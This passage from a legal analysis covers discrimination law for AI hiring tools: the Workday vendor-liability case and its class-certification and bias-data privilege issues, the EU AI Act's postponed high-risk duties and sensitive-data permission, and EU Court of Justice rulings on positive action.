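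For members of a small group, the dispute over class certification matters almost as much as the question of agency. Only six of them may apply for a given job, so they need results from many jobs and employers to show a disparity. If Workday convinces the court that each job needs its own case, many such groups will be unable to prove a disparity. A ruling by this court would not bind other courts, so a lasting answer on vendors' liability would have to come from an appeal.

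An employer that wants to know how well a vendor tested its product should also ask for the test results before signing the contract, because a lawsuit may not reveal them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results.

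### Hiring systems in the European Union

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, much as US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. An employer can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. He et al. stress that courts assess this justification case by case, so a model that satisfies a fairness metric may still be unlawful.

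The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires their providers to look for and reduce discriminatory bias during development, and to monitor the systems once they are in use. Training data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess, but the Act sets no minimum number, so it is unclear whether 40 records out of 2,000 would be enough.

An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, has postponed these duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that their start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old model indefinitely without these duties,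 but discrimination law would still apply.

The amendment also changed the rules on data. Europe's restrictions on sensitive data cover ethnicity, religion and health, but not sex or age. Article 4a of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick notes that the amended Act extends this permission beyond those providers and requires safeguards such as pseudonymisation, but does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Anyone relying on the permission must first consider synthetic or non-sensitive data. There is a good argument that these are inadequate for a small group, because synthetic records generated from 40 people contain no new information about the group.

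It is less clear how far the permission covers monitoring a system in use. He and colleagues found that the earlier version applied only to development, and the new article's first paragraph still refers to the same rules on training and test data. Either way, permission to check for bias does not itself allow selecting people by group.

### Positive action in Europe

Positive action is the European term for measures that favour an under-represented group. Most of the leading decisions on it by the EU's Court of Justice concern women in public employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a rule that automatically gave women preference over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted such a preference because a man could still be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that gave priority to a less qualified woman.

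A hiring quota that overrides qualifications would therefore be unlawful, and so would ranking within groups whenever it put a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one. Interview floors are more likely to be allowed than in the United States, because in *Badeck* (2000) the Court accepted a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where women were under-represented.

These cases don't settle what "equally qualified" means when scores are noisy. An employer could argue that two applicants are equally qualified if the difference between their scores is within measurement error, as in score banding. But if the band is wide, a tie-break becomes a substantial preference, and a court might look for other evidence of who is better qualified.

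For ethnicity and disability, much depends on national law, because the EU directives permit positive action without requiring it. In Germany, for example, employers with at least 20 jobs must generally fill 5% of them with severely disabled people or pay a levy.
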